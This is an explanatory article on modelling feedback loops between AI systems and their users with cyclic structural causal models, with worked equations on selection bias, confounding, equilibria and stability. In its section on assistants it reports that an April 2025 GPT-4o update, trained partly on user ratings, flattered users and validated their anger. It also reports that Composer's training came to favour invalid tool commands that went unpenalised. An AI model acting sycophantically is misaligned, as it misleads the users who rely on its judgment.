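# Modelling feedback loops between AI systems and their users with cyclic causal models

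## Deployment feedback loops and the causal concepts needed to model them

A deployment feedback loop arises when an AI system changes its users or their behaviour and its developers then update the system on data from those users. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, have worked this way for years. Some developers of AI assistants now also train on ratings and conversations from their users. Each version of the system therefore partly shapes the data used to produce the next. A causal model of the loop specifies which quantities affect which others, so that an analyst can work out how much the system has changed its users and what a different design would do. Cyclic causal models allow loops, which most commonly used causal models forbid, but they require some extra mathematics.

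YouTube's recommender is a large example. When a viewer opens the homepage, the system fills it with videos from a library of billions. *Exposure* is what a system shows or says to a user, as distinct from what the user chooses. The viewer might click on a video about sourdough, watch most of it and scroll past the other videos, and YouTube logs this response. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model adapted for the site learns from such logs. Each training example lists the videos a user watched, with details such as the channel, the share of the video watched and the watch time. Engineers train the model on these histories, then fine-tune it to output the videos that users clicked, favouring clicks that score well on a handcrafted reward. The updated model fills the next homepage, probably with more videos about bread, and the viewer responds to those.

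The rounds follow one another quickly. Tandon (2025), in *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, reported that this training runs on a schedule of days and hours, because a new release has to become recommendable while it is still new. Tandon also reported that recommendations drive a large majority of watch time, so earlier versions of the system prompted most of the viewing in the log. YouTube tells users that the homepage relies mainly on their watch history and that the system learns every day from over 80 billion signals. *TAGR* (2026) describes a recommender of live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that trains continually on small batches of fresh interactions and periodically updates the machines that serve more than 400 million users a day. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) simplifies each round to three arrows, from users to data, from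 data to model, and from model back to users.

An assistant can go through the same round. The exposure is its reply, and the response may be a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or an irritated follow-up. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its coding agent Composer by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which Cursor serves a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

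OpenAI's feedback loop involved user ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company thought that the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift, though the update also contained other changes. Users' messages also contain feedback, but it is noisy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on this feedback raised scores on MTBench, a conversation benchmark, but not on a harder one.

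### Selective data, changed behaviour and changed preferences

A log could tilt further towards cooking videos every month for several reasons. One is *selective data*, which means that the log holds responses only to what the system showed. Suppose a viewer's preferences stay the same, and they would watch 60 percent of the cooking clips and 60 percent of the chess clips they are offered. If the model offers 80 cooking clips and 20 chess clips in the first week, the log gains 48 cooking views and 12 chess views. A new model that fits the views and ignores the offers will give cooking four times the weight of chess.

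In the second week, the new model offers 100 cooking clips, of which the viewer watches 60, and no chess clips. The viewer's *behaviour* has changed because they no longer watch chess, but there would still be a 60 percent chance of their watching a chess clip if offered one. A *preference shift* is a change in what the user would choose or endorse under fixed conditions. Detecting one would require making the same offer twice, such as fifty clips of each kind before and after a year of cooking videos, and finding that the viewing rates for chess and cooking had diverged. The ordinary log doesn't allow this comparison because it contains no chess offers in the second week, so even dividing views by offers gives no new information about chess.

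Pinterest, the image-sharing service, encountered the selection problem in its recommender. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) explains that the first ranking model was trained on logged results that no model had ranked. Once deployed, that model affected which examples were available to train every later model, and the images in the training data no longer resembled the images the system had to rank. The engineers responded by showing a random sample of candidates in random order for a small percentage of requests. Models trained on data from these requests performed better than models trained on the biased data.

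Selection can be subtler than a choice of topics. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows suggestions only when it is sufficiently confident, so acceptances and rejections exist only for confident suggestions. When training Composer, the engineers at first discarded examples containing invalid tool commands. Training then came to favour invalid commands on tasks the model would probably fail, because discarded examples were never penalised. This did not require any change in programmers' preferences. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting the invalid commands as failures.

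The same distinction applies to lending. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) takes its lending examples from earlier work on feedback loops. A bank that can observe repayment only on the loans it approved has selective data. If its risk score leads it to charge a customer a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely, the bank has changed the outcome itself.

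Users' behaviour can change considerably even when their preferences stay fixed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences for each item were constant by assumption. They scored each item by multiplying the part of its value that the user already knew about by the item's rank in the recommended list raised to the power −0.8, and the user chose the item with the highest score. An item ranked tenth therefore needed about six times as much known value as the top-ranked item to beat it. The recommenders made users' choices more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened this effect without a corresponding gain in utility. Therefore, if users of a real platform begin to behave more alike, this is weak evidence that their preferences are becoming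 more similar.

Whether a recommender appears to raise or lower variety also depends on the comparison. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Each simulated person took an item from the recommender with a set probability and otherwise chose alone. Individual consumption became less varied over the course of any one run, whichever recommender was used. But it could still be more varied at the end of runs with heavier recommender use than at the end of runs with lighter use.

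Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model changing user preferences in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They use *filter bubble* for the system's narrow selection of content and *echo chamber* for an interest that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens. In their simulation, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it rises or falls slightly, depending on whether the user clicks. Under this rule, interests drift to extremes even if the system picks items at random, though more slowly. The researchers assumed the rule rather than estimating it from people, so the result depends on interests reinforcing themselves in this way. If they do, the recommender's design mostly affects how fast interests drift.

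### Equations, graphs and interventions

Distinguishing these explanations requires a notation for causes. A *structural equation* gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Let H be the hours a person watches in a week, R the number of recommendations they receive, and U the noise, with H = 0.1R + U. Ten more recommendations add an hour. The equals sign means that the right side determines the left. Rearranging the equation as R = 10(H − U) is valid algebra but makes a false causal claim. Someone who watches longer because of a broken leg does not receive more recommendations as a result, unless a separate equation makes R depend on H.

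A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of such equations, one per variable, with a probability distribution for the noise. Its *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow into that node from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. An *intervention*, written do(R = 20), replaces the equation for R with the constant 20 and leaves the other equations unchanged. It represents an experiment in which somebody sets R regardless of what would normally determine it. Selecting the people in a log who happened to receive 20 recommendations is a different operation and can give a very different answer.

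Suppose half of all viewers are chess fans, and the recommender shows a chess video to 90 percent of the fans and 10 percent of everyone else. Because fans also search for chess themselves, 50 percent of them watch some that day without the recommendation, and 60 percent watch some with it. For the others, the figures are 5 and 15 percent. The recommendation therefore raises the chance of watching by 10 percentage points in both groups. In the log, however, 55.5 percent of viewers who received it watched chess, against 9.5 percent of those who did not, a gap of 46 points. Most of the gap arises because fans are more likely both to receive the recommendation and to watch chess. This is *confounding*, and Chaney and colleagues describe the same structure, in which users' preferences influence both their present choices and, through their past choices, the recommendations they receive.

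A causal quantity is *identified* if the available kind of data and the stated assumptions fix its value, given an unlimited sample. If two models with different effects would generate exactly the same log, more logging cannot show which is right. In the chess example, a log that records who is a fan identifies the true effect of 10 points, because comparisons among fans and among non-fans both give 10 points.

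Real logs seldom include users' tastes, but they can include the recommender's predictions of those tastes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adjusts for the prediction instead of taste. If taste affects the recommendation only through the prediction, recommendations do not depend on taste among users with the same prediction, so comparing these users removes the confounding. This requires that some users with the same prediction receive different recommendations.

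### Why feedback needs a cyclic graph

Draw two nodes, P for preference and E for exposure. In an acyclic graph no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, which leaves only three possibilities: no arrow, E → P, or P → E. Under E → P, an experimenter who changes people's preferences by some outside means, such as a cooking course, will see no change in their exposure. Under P → E, an experimenter who changes exposure will see no change in preference. If both experiments produce a change, all three graphs are wrong. A hidden common cause of P and E does not rescue them, because it makes the two variables correlated without making either respond when somebody sets the other. The graph needs both arrows, and the two arrows form a cycle. (Dates on the variables offer another way out, since today's preference can affect tomorrow's exposure without any dated variable affecting itself.)

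In an acyclic model, one can compute the variables one after another, so the equations always have exactly one solution. In a cyclic model, the equations have to be solved together. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that there may then be no solution, or several with different probability distributions, and that an intervention can turn a solvable model into an unsolvable one. The paper therefore defines an SCM by its equations and noise distribution alone. A solution is a separate object, a set of random variables that satisfies the equations with probability one, and its existence has to be proved.

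For a system that runs in rounds, it is natural to solve for an *equilibrium*, a state that the update rules leave unchanged. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy model in which a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then gains the quality of the recommended video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. With quality held at 1, the equilibrium span is 2, since halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again, and watch time is also 2. If quality then rises permanently to 2, watch time doubles at once to 4 while the span is still 2. The span then climbs towards a new equilibrium of 4, and watch time towards 8. The paper distinguishes a user's internal state (here the span) from the outputs a platform can record (here watch time). The rise in watch time from 2 to 4 is a change in behaviour alone and the rise from 4 to 8 reflects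 a change in the viewer, but the unit of measurement does not distinguish them.

Simultaneous equations are much older than recommender systems. Bongers and colleagues trace SCMs to models in genetics in 1921 and to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, among others. Economists needed simultaneous equations for markets, where price depends on quantity and quantity on price. Haavelmo argued that fitting each equation separately by least squares generally gives wrong coefficients, because the other equations make its explanatory variables correlated with its noise. In 1953 Herbert Simon gave a procedure for finding a causal order in a set of equations. It solves the smallest group of equations that can determine its own variables, substitutes the results into the remaining equations, and repeats. Variables solved for earlier are causally prior to the later ones that depend on them. Price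 and quantity are solved for together, so the procedure puts neither before the other.

### The running example

The smallest model of a loop between a system and its users has two equations:

P = aE + U_P

E = bP + cZ + U_E

P is the strength of a user's preference for some topic, and E is how much of that topic the system shows. Preference equals a times exposure plus U_P, and exposure equals b times preference plus c times a push Z plus U_E. The noise terms U_P and U_E stand for everything else that shapes preference and exposure, respectively, and are independent with variance 1. The coefficients are a = 0.4, b = 0.9 and c = 1. The coefficient b combines several steps, in which preference affects what the user watches, watching produces logged data, and retraining on that data leads to new exposure.

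Z is a push that the platform assigns at random, such as extra cooking videos for users drawn by lottery. Random assignment makes Z independent of both noise terms. Z appears only in the exposure equation, so it can affect preference only through exposure. This makes Z an *instrument*, a source of variation that moves one variable in the loop and affects the others only through that variable. Simon's procedure would solve for Z first and then for P and E together.

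Under do(E = e), the exposure equation drops out, and raising e by one unit raises every user's preference by 0.4, the coefficient a. This is the *direct effect* of exposure. A lasting push to exposure through Z has a further effect, because the changed preference feeds back into exposure.

A loop exists if and only if a and b are both nonzero. For YouTube and Cursor, the engineering documents are strong evidence that b is nonzero, because the developers built their systems to respond to what users do. The documents contain almost no evidence about a. If a is zero, the log is still selective and people may still watch whatever the system shows them, as in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, but their preferences do not change.

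One trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by the product ab, called the *loop gain*, which measures the loop's strength. Here it is 0.36. Estimating it from a log is hard because P and E each affect the other, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a case in a related model where estimation is easier. The paper deals with performative prediction, in which predictions influence what they predict. Suppose a video's average watch time depends partly on its fixed quality and partly, with coefficient β, on the watch time the platform predicted, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Under plain least-squares retraining, each change in the model is then β times the previous change, so β can be calculated from three successive models. The calculation fails if quality or the audience's response changes between rounds.

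*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies whether and where the feedback loop settles. It models a generator of images or text that learns from the outputs its users pick, while the users' preferences drift towards what it produces. Earlier work had mostly held preferences fixed. If the generator has no other training data, each item has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that item, and an item with a large enough head start takes over completely. Mixing enough fixed reference data into each round leaves one equilibrium, which the system reaches from any starting point.

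A feedback loop can also settle at a strictly worse outcome than it started with, even when the AI and its users have aligned incentives. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues find such cases in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, where the AI is retrained on its interactions with adapting users.

The two equations cannot establish whether preferences changed or only behaviour did, because P is defined as a preference. If an analyst replaces P with the clicks and watch times that a platform records, a coefficient of 0.4 may mean only that people watch more of what they see more of.

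## Choosing the variables and the time scale of the model

The running example contains no responses, no retraining and no dates. Whether it needs them depends on what the model is for. Dean and colleagues list four uses for a *formal interaction model*, their name for a mathematical account of how an AI system and its users change each other. A developer can build the model into a simulator, estimate its parameters to monitor a live system, forecast what a new algorithm would do to users, or control an unwanted effect by looking for a design that limits it. These uses call for different models. A simulator needs an exact rule for every reaction, monitoring needs measurable quantities, and forecasting benefits from a simple model whose main drivers are easy to see. Most of the recommender models in their survey served forecasting and control, and few served monitoring.

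### Which variables to include

Dean and colleagues distinguish internal state from output in both the system and its users, and the outputs of each are inputs to the other. For a recommender or an assistant, this suggests five variables: the user's latent preference, the exposure, the response, the model's parameters, and whatever the platform stores about the user, such as followed accounts or an assistant's memory of earlier chats.

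The running example combines several of these into the coefficient b. Suppose one unit of preference adds 0.6 hours of watching, and each extra hour of watching adds 1.5 units of exposure once the platform has retrained. Then b = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. This single coefficient is enough to compute the equilibrium, but it cannot represent a freeze on retraining, because a freeze cuts only the link between watching and the model's parameters. A variable that somebody might intervene on should usually have its own equation.

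Analysts can easily leave stored state out of a model. For example, a person might follow twenty cooking accounts in January and lose interest by June. The feed still shows cooking because the follows persist, and the person still watches some of it. If the model omits followed accounts, it can attribute January's influence only to the person's preference, so an analyst who fits it will wrongly infer a lasting taste for cooking. The same problem arises if an assistant saves a note that a user likes blunt answers and keeps giving them, but the model omits the note.

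A model that covers a longer period may also need an equation for the catalogue. Creators compete for recommendations, so a platform that favours cooking will probably end up with more cooking videos to recommend. Dean and colleagues found that researchers had mostly modelled viewers and creators separately.

### One user or a population

An individual-level model represents each user's state. A population-level model represents the distribution of users, as performative prediction does, and can miss changes in individuals. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites a result by Lanzetti and colleagues in which recommendations influence each person's opinion while the distribution of opinions can stay the same. If half the users move from 0.2 to 0.6 on some opinion scale and the other half move from 0.6 to 0.2, the distribution is unchanged even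 though every user's opinion has changed.

Treating each user as a separate loop can miss how users affect one another, because one model usually serves them all. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that learns from many users at once, while each user's preferences drift towards what it recommends. The users never meet, but they influence one another's preferences through the shared model, and the heaviest users tend to have the most influence. On a platform with millions of users, a modeller can usually ignore the effect of one person's data on everyone else, but the effect of a large group's data is harder to ignore.

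### Unrolling the loop in time

*Unrolling* a loop means giving every variable one copy per time step and drawing arrows only from earlier copies to later ones. Following the arrows can then never lead back to the starting point, so the graph is acyclic and the standard causal methods apply.

Krauth and colleagues unroll a recommender in this way. Their graph starts with a set of recommendations that the system makes at random. These recommendations affect the ratings, because people are more likely to rate what the system shows them. The recommendations and ratings determine the system's estimate of users' preferences, which determines the second set of recommendations. The pattern then repeats, with each new estimate drawing on all the earlier recommendations and ratings. Users' true preferences, which nobody observes, have an arrow to the ratings at every step.

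Let A be the recommendations, R the ratings and M the system's estimate, which is the prediction that the researchers adjust for. The effect of recommending a at step t is

P(R_t | do(A_t = a)) = Σ P(R_t | A_t = a, M_{t−1}) P(M_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the possible values of the estimate. The researchers turn this into a training method, *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL), which weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would make that recommendation. A film that had a 5 percent chance of appearing counts ten times as much as one that had a 50 percent chance. Simple weighting breaks down when the probability is zero, as it is on a platform that never recommends the same item to a user twice. CAFL then borrows ratings from other steps, on the assumption that a recommendation has the same effect on a user's rating at every step.

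The evidence for CAFL comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. CAFL made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation built from MovieLens film ratings, but more alike in one based on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Training on randomly chosen items also made recommendations more alike in the second simulation, so feedback probably didn't cause the similarity there.

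The researchers hold true preferences fixed, so no arrow enters them in this graph, and the loop can bias the data and the recommendations but cannot change the preferences. They sketch an extension in which preferences vary with time. If exposure did change preferences, the adjustment would still work within each step, since recommendations would still depend on preferences only through the estimate. But pooling the steps would be a mistake, because ratings from January and June would reflect different tastes.

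A model of preference shift therefore needs a dated preference and an arrow into it from earlier exposure. The running example becomes

P_{t+1} = aE_t + U_P

E_t = bP_t + cZ + U_E

with each user's noise terms held fixed over time. If the platform raises Z by one unit and keeps it there, preference is 0.4 higher after one step, 0.544 higher after two and 0.596 higher after three. It approaches 0.625, which is the equilibrium effect ac/(1 − ab).

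### Keeping the cycle

Other researchers draw the loop as a loop. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, argue that a single acyclic snapshot cannot capture how a recommender's data arise. Their graph has four nodes: the user, the item shown, whether the user likes it, and the history of past items and reactions. History affects which item appears. It also affects whether the user likes it, since someone who has just watched a dozen action films may be tired of them. The graph has four loops, all of which pass through the history:

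- history carries over into the next history
- history affects the item shown, which enters the history
- history affects the user's liking, which enters the history
- history affects the item shown, which affects the user's liking, which enters the history

To compute with this graph, however, Xu and colleagues unroll it in time and adjust for the user and the history at each step. They never solve the equations simultaneously, so the cyclic graph is shorthand for the unrolled model. To keep recommendations from narrowing, their method then averages the predicted liking over the real history and nine invented ones, in which, for example, the user ignored the last recommendation and liked something very different. With one recommender, GRU4Rec, the change in the diversity of recommendations between two periods of MovieLens data fell from 0.996 to 0.743, while the hit rate (how often the held-out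 item appeared in the top ten) barely moved, from 78.0 to 77.7 percent. With another, STAMP, the change in diversity fell only from 2.120 to 2.111. These tests used old logs, so no user responded to the altered recommendations.

*Rolling up* an unrolled graph means merging the dated copies of each variable, which loses information about timing. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) gives an example of two different unrolled graphs that roll up into the same cyclic graph. An arrow from exposure to preference in a cyclic graph may stand for an effect that arrives the next day or the next month.

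Giving the variables dates also helps explain where cycles come from. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that causes precede effects. It follows that two variables can cause each other only if at least one of them covers several points in time. For example, a headache at eight may lead someone to take aspirin at nine, which affects the headache at ten. Each of these effects runs in one direction, but the day's total aspirin and total headache affect each other. Similarly, a user's average preference and average exposure in March form a cycle even though no single day contains one.

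A cyclic SCM whose equations hold simultaneously usually describes where such a process settles. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) sets out a common interpretation, in which the equations are update rules and the solution is the state they converge to. Under this interpretation, a static cyclic model suits equilibrium behaviour, or data sampled more coarsely than the fastest feedback loop. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the system settle into a unique attracting state and that the analyst observe only that state. The stricter condition is safer for platform data. A monthly average is coarser than a daily loop, but if the platform changed its algorithm on the 20th, the average mixes the old equilibrium, the new one and the days in between.

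Averages also make interventions ambiguous. A platform can raise a user's average exposure to cooking content in March by showing an extra hour of it every day, or by leaving the feed alone until the last three days and then filling it with cooking. The monthly average may be the same either way, but if tastes change slowly, the user's preference on 1 April will differ. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) examines when a system with a clear causal direction at fine resolution also has a causal model for its coarse variables, and notes that earlier derivations of equilibrium equations from differential equations needed fairly restrictive conditions. An analyst who writes do(E = e) for a monthly average should therefore state how the platform would spread the exposure over the month.

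### What published models of preference change assume

Cyclic and unrolled models both need a rule for how exposure changes preference. Researchers have mostly chosen these rules for plausibility or convenience, and the choice can determine the conclusion in advance.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences p and an item q as vectors of length one, whose components might stand for genres or themes. The user's affinity for the item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the preference becomes

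p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length one, where η sets the size of the step. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, a pattern known as *biased assimilation*. Suppose η is 0.1 and a user's affinity for an item is 0.5. Ten showings raise the affinity to 0.83 and twenty raise it to 0.97. A user who starts at −0.5 goes to −0.83 and then −0.97.

In this model, repeatedly showing a user an item leads to complete liking or complete dislike, unless the user's affinity for it is exactly zero. Users never get bored, so a recommender designed to get high ratings can find any item the user mildly likes and show it forever. This strategy would do badly with real users who tire of repetition, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people do. Making users less sensitive over time slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. The more useful result is that a recommender with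 a sufficiently varied catalogue can choose a mix of items that keeps preferences close to where they started.

The drift to extremes in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues comes from a simpler rule. A user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes μ by δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ. At μ = 1 the click probability is 73 percent, so each showing changes interest by 0.46δ on average. If δ is positive, strong interests tend to grow and strong dislikes to deepen without limit. Jiang and colleagues call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. The user's interest has no stable resting point, so an equilibrium model cannot represent this user.

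The result depends on the sign of δ. If δ is negative, a click reduces interest, as it might for a news story the user has now read, and the same rule moves interest back towards zero. The researchers drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of their items should have behaved this way. Their statement that interest in every item goes to infinity holds only for the other half. The model also treats items as independent, which Xu and colleagues object is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, a common technique that predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of similar users.

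In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, a user's preferences move a fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, whether or not the user likes it. A recommendation therefore cannot make a user like an item less, and preferences always end up as a blend of the items in the catalogue. The number of possible end points depends on how strongly the recommender favours the items it ranks highest. In an example with three items, all users reached the same preferences when the parameter for this was 7, but when it was 8, their final preferences depended on their initial ones.

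The recommender in this model wrongly assumes that preferences are fixed, yet its estimate of a single user's preferences still converges to the truth. Its predictions become accurate partly because the user's preferences have changed. A real platform's rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't influenced its users' tastes.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume instead that people have an innate opinion that they tend to return to. Without social influence, the new opinion of a user who clicks is a weighted average of the innate opinion, the current opinion and the recommendation. A user who doesn't click averages only the first two. Suppose the weights after a click are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the innate opinion is 0 and the platform always recommends content at 1. A user who clicks every time settles at 0.57. If the user then stops clicking, the opinion halves at every step and approaches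 0. In the full model, users can also protect themselves by clicking less whenever they notice their opinion has drifted.

The running example has a similar baseline, because preference falls back to U_P when exposure returns to zero. The other three models have no baseline, so preferences stay where the last showing left them. Researchers could test this difference by ending an exposure and measuring whether the change in preference fades. A modeller who includes a baseline has already assumed that changes in preference do not last once their cause is removed.

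### Matching the model to the speeds of the loop

The choice between a cyclic and an unrolled model depends on how long users take to change, how long the platform waits between updates, and how long a period each data point covers. If users respond within hours, the platform retrains its AI system weekly, and the data are monthly averages, a cyclic equilibrium model may be adequate, provided that the loop reaches an equilibrium. If tastes change over months and the AI system is updated daily, the modeller should unroll the slow part of the loop by using a separate preference variable for each time step, and solve only the fast part as an equilibrium. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the same separation of time scales in physics, where observers measure a gas over times far longer than its molecules take to move.

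In the weekly case, with the values of the running example, a lasting push of one unit changes preference by an average of 0.54 over the first four rounds and 0.62 over the next four, close to the equilibrium effect of 0.625. The first month's data therefore somewhat understate the equilibrium effect, but later data can be used to estimate it. How quickly the effect settles depends on the loop gain. At the example's gain of 0.36, three rounds complete 95 percent of the eventual change. At a gain of 0.9 this takes 29 rounds, more than half a year of weekly retraining, and the monthly data would need an unrolled model.

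For the slow case, suppose that exposure adjusts to preference within the day, but preference closes only 2 percent of its remaining gap each day:

P_{t+1} = P_t + 0.02(aE_t + U_P − P_t)

The equilibrium is the same as before, since the gap is zero at the same point. Lankireddy and colleagues found something similar in their model, where the relative speed of the user and the algorithm changes the path but not the set of equilibria. (If there are several equilibria, the path may still determine which one a user reaches.) But the effect measured in an experiment of a given length does change. In the last column below, b is zero, so preference no longer affects exposure and there is no loop.

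| Days since the push began | Effect on preference, slow tastes with feedback | Effect on preference, slow tastes without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| 90 | 0.429 | 0.335 |
| 365 | 0.619 | 0.400 |

An analyst who ran this experiment for a month and treated the result as an equilibrium would find about a third of the eventual effect. After 80 days the estimate would pass 0.4, and the analyst could easily mistake it for the direct effect. An effect that keeps growing as the observation window gets longer is the clearest sign that an equilibrium model does not fit the window.

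A growing effect is not enough to demonstrate feedback, because the effect also grows in the column without a loop. After a month the two columns differ by only 0.018, which few experiments could detect. The effect might also appear to grow because users who disliked the extra videos left the platform and dropped out of the data.

Another warning sign is an effect that outlasts the push. In the slow version with feedback, 68 percent of the accumulated difference in preference remains 30 days after the push ends. Almost none would remain if an equilibrium model with fast adjustment were right. But stored state can produce the same persistence in what people watch. Users who received extra cooking videos may have followed cooking accounts, so the analyst should check follows before concluding that tastes change slowly.

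The opposite mistake is to fit an unrolled model to data that are too coarse for it. If the loop runs daily and the data are monthly, most of the feedback happens within a single data point. The estimated effect of last month's exposure on this month's preference may then be close to zero, while exposure and preference are correlated within each month in a way the model doesn't explain. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) warns that an unsuitable sampling rate can hide causal relations. An equilibrium can also hide them, because some relations become visible only when an intervention pushes the system away from it. A platform with years of stable monthly data could estimate an equilibrium and still be unable to predict how its users would behave in the weeks after it deleted their watch histories.

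## Checking that the loop has an equilibrium and reaches it

An equilibrium model of a feedback loop can fail because its equations have no solution or several, or because they have exactly one solution that the real loop never reaches. The second failure is easier to miss because solving the equations still gives an answer.

### Solving the equations

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the 2016 paper on cyclic SCMs, gives two small examples of models without a unique solution. Written with P for preference and E for exposure, the first is P = E and E = P. Every number is a solution, so the model is compatible with any distribution of preferences. The second is P = E + 1 and E = P, which has no solution.

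A model is *uniquely solvable* if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise. The variables then have a single well-defined distribution. To check the running example, substitute the exposure equation into the preference equation and collect the terms in P:

P = a(bP + cZ + U_E) + U_P

(1 − ab)P = U_P + aU_E + acZ

P = (U_P + aU_E + acZ)/(1 − ab)

The last step works unless ab = 1, so unique solvability fails only in that case. (A linear model with more variables is uniquely solvable exactly when a matrix built from its coefficients has an inverse.) With the usual values, the loop gain is 0.36 and 1 − ab is 0.64, so a unit push raises preference by 0.4/0.64 = 0.625 and exposure by 1/0.64 = 1.56. Exposure rises by more than the push because the platform also responds to the stronger preference. The graph is the same whether ab is 0.36 or 1, so an analyst cannot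 check solvability from the graph alone.

A diversity rule shows how an intervention can destroy solvability. Suppose a platform subtracts an amount D from a topic's exposure, and D grows with the user's preference:

P = E + U_P

E = P − D + U_E

D = 0.5P

These equations have one solution, P = 2(U_P + U_E). If an engineer replaces the adaptive diversity rule with a fixed deduction, D = 1, the equations give P = P − 1 + U_P + U_E, which no value of P satisfies unless the two noise terms add up to 1. The loop now has a gain of 1, which the diversity rule had reduced. If the loop runs in rounds with constant noise, each round changes preference by U_P + U_E − 1, so preference drifts indefinitely. Bongers and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which a second intervention makes the model solvable again. Here, setting E = 2 would do this, giving P = 2 + U_P.

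Checking the original equations is therefore not enough. A *simple* SCM is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables, meaning that if the analyst fixes all the variables outside the subset at any values, the remaining equations have exactly one solution. Setting variables of a simple SCM to constants always gives another simple SCM, so every such intervention has a well-defined result. The running example is simple whenever ab is not 1. The diversity model isn't simple, because fixing D leaves P and E without a unique solution.

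### A solution that the loop never reaches

If the direct effect a rises from 0.4 to 1.25, the loop gain becomes 1.125. The equations still have exactly one solution, but the equilibrium effect of a unit push is now 1.25/(1 − 1.125) = −10. Taken literally, this means that showing people more cooking videos makes them like cooking much less, even though every coefficient in the model is positive.

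Running the loop in rounds gives a different answer. The push raises preference by 1.25 after one round, 2.66 after two, 22.5 after ten and 95.5 after twenty. After n rounds the increase is 10(1.125ⁿ − 1), which grows without limit. The −10 is an equilibrium, since a preference lowered by exactly 10 when the push began would stay there, with the push and the feedback cancelling out. But a preference at any other point moves further from −10 in every round, so −10 does not predict the effect of the push.

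The missing property is *stability*, meaning that the system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. When the running example updates in rounds, it is stable if the loop gain is strictly between −1 and 1. In reality, a user's preference for cooking and cooking's share of the feed can't grow forever, since that share can't exceed 100%. An estimated gain above 1 therefore suggests that the linear equations hold only over a limited range.

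Stable loops can also give unreliable predictions if the gain is close to 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, the predicted equilibrium effect is 10. If the true direct effect a is 1.05, which is 5 percent higher, the equilibrium effect is about 19, nearly double the prediction.

A model is uniquely solvable and converges if updating all its variables together multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed factor below 1, whatever the noise. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* proves that such a model is simple, using a theorem that also implies that repeated updates lead to the solution from any starting point. The running example meets the condition with a factor of 0.9, the larger of a and b. The guarantee still holds after an intervention that adds a constant to an equation or multiplies it by a factor between −1 and 1, such as a policy that halves how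 much exposure responds to everything that normally determines it. The condition is stricter than necessary and depends on the units. A loop with a = 0.4 and b = 2 is stable, with a gain of 0.8, but fails the condition unless exposure is measured in larger units.

### From differential equations to structural equations

A structural equation need not itself be an update rule. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start with a system that changes continuously and derive the structural equations from its equilibrium. For the running example, suppose preference and exposure each close the gap to their target at their own speed, r or s:

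dP/dt = r(aE + U_P − P)

dE/dt = s(bP + cZ + U_E − E)

At equilibrium both rates of change are zero, so the expressions in brackets must be zero. Solving the first bracket for P and the second for E gives the two equations of the running example. The speeds r and s don't appear in these equations, so a loop that settles overnight can have the same SCM as one that takes ten years.

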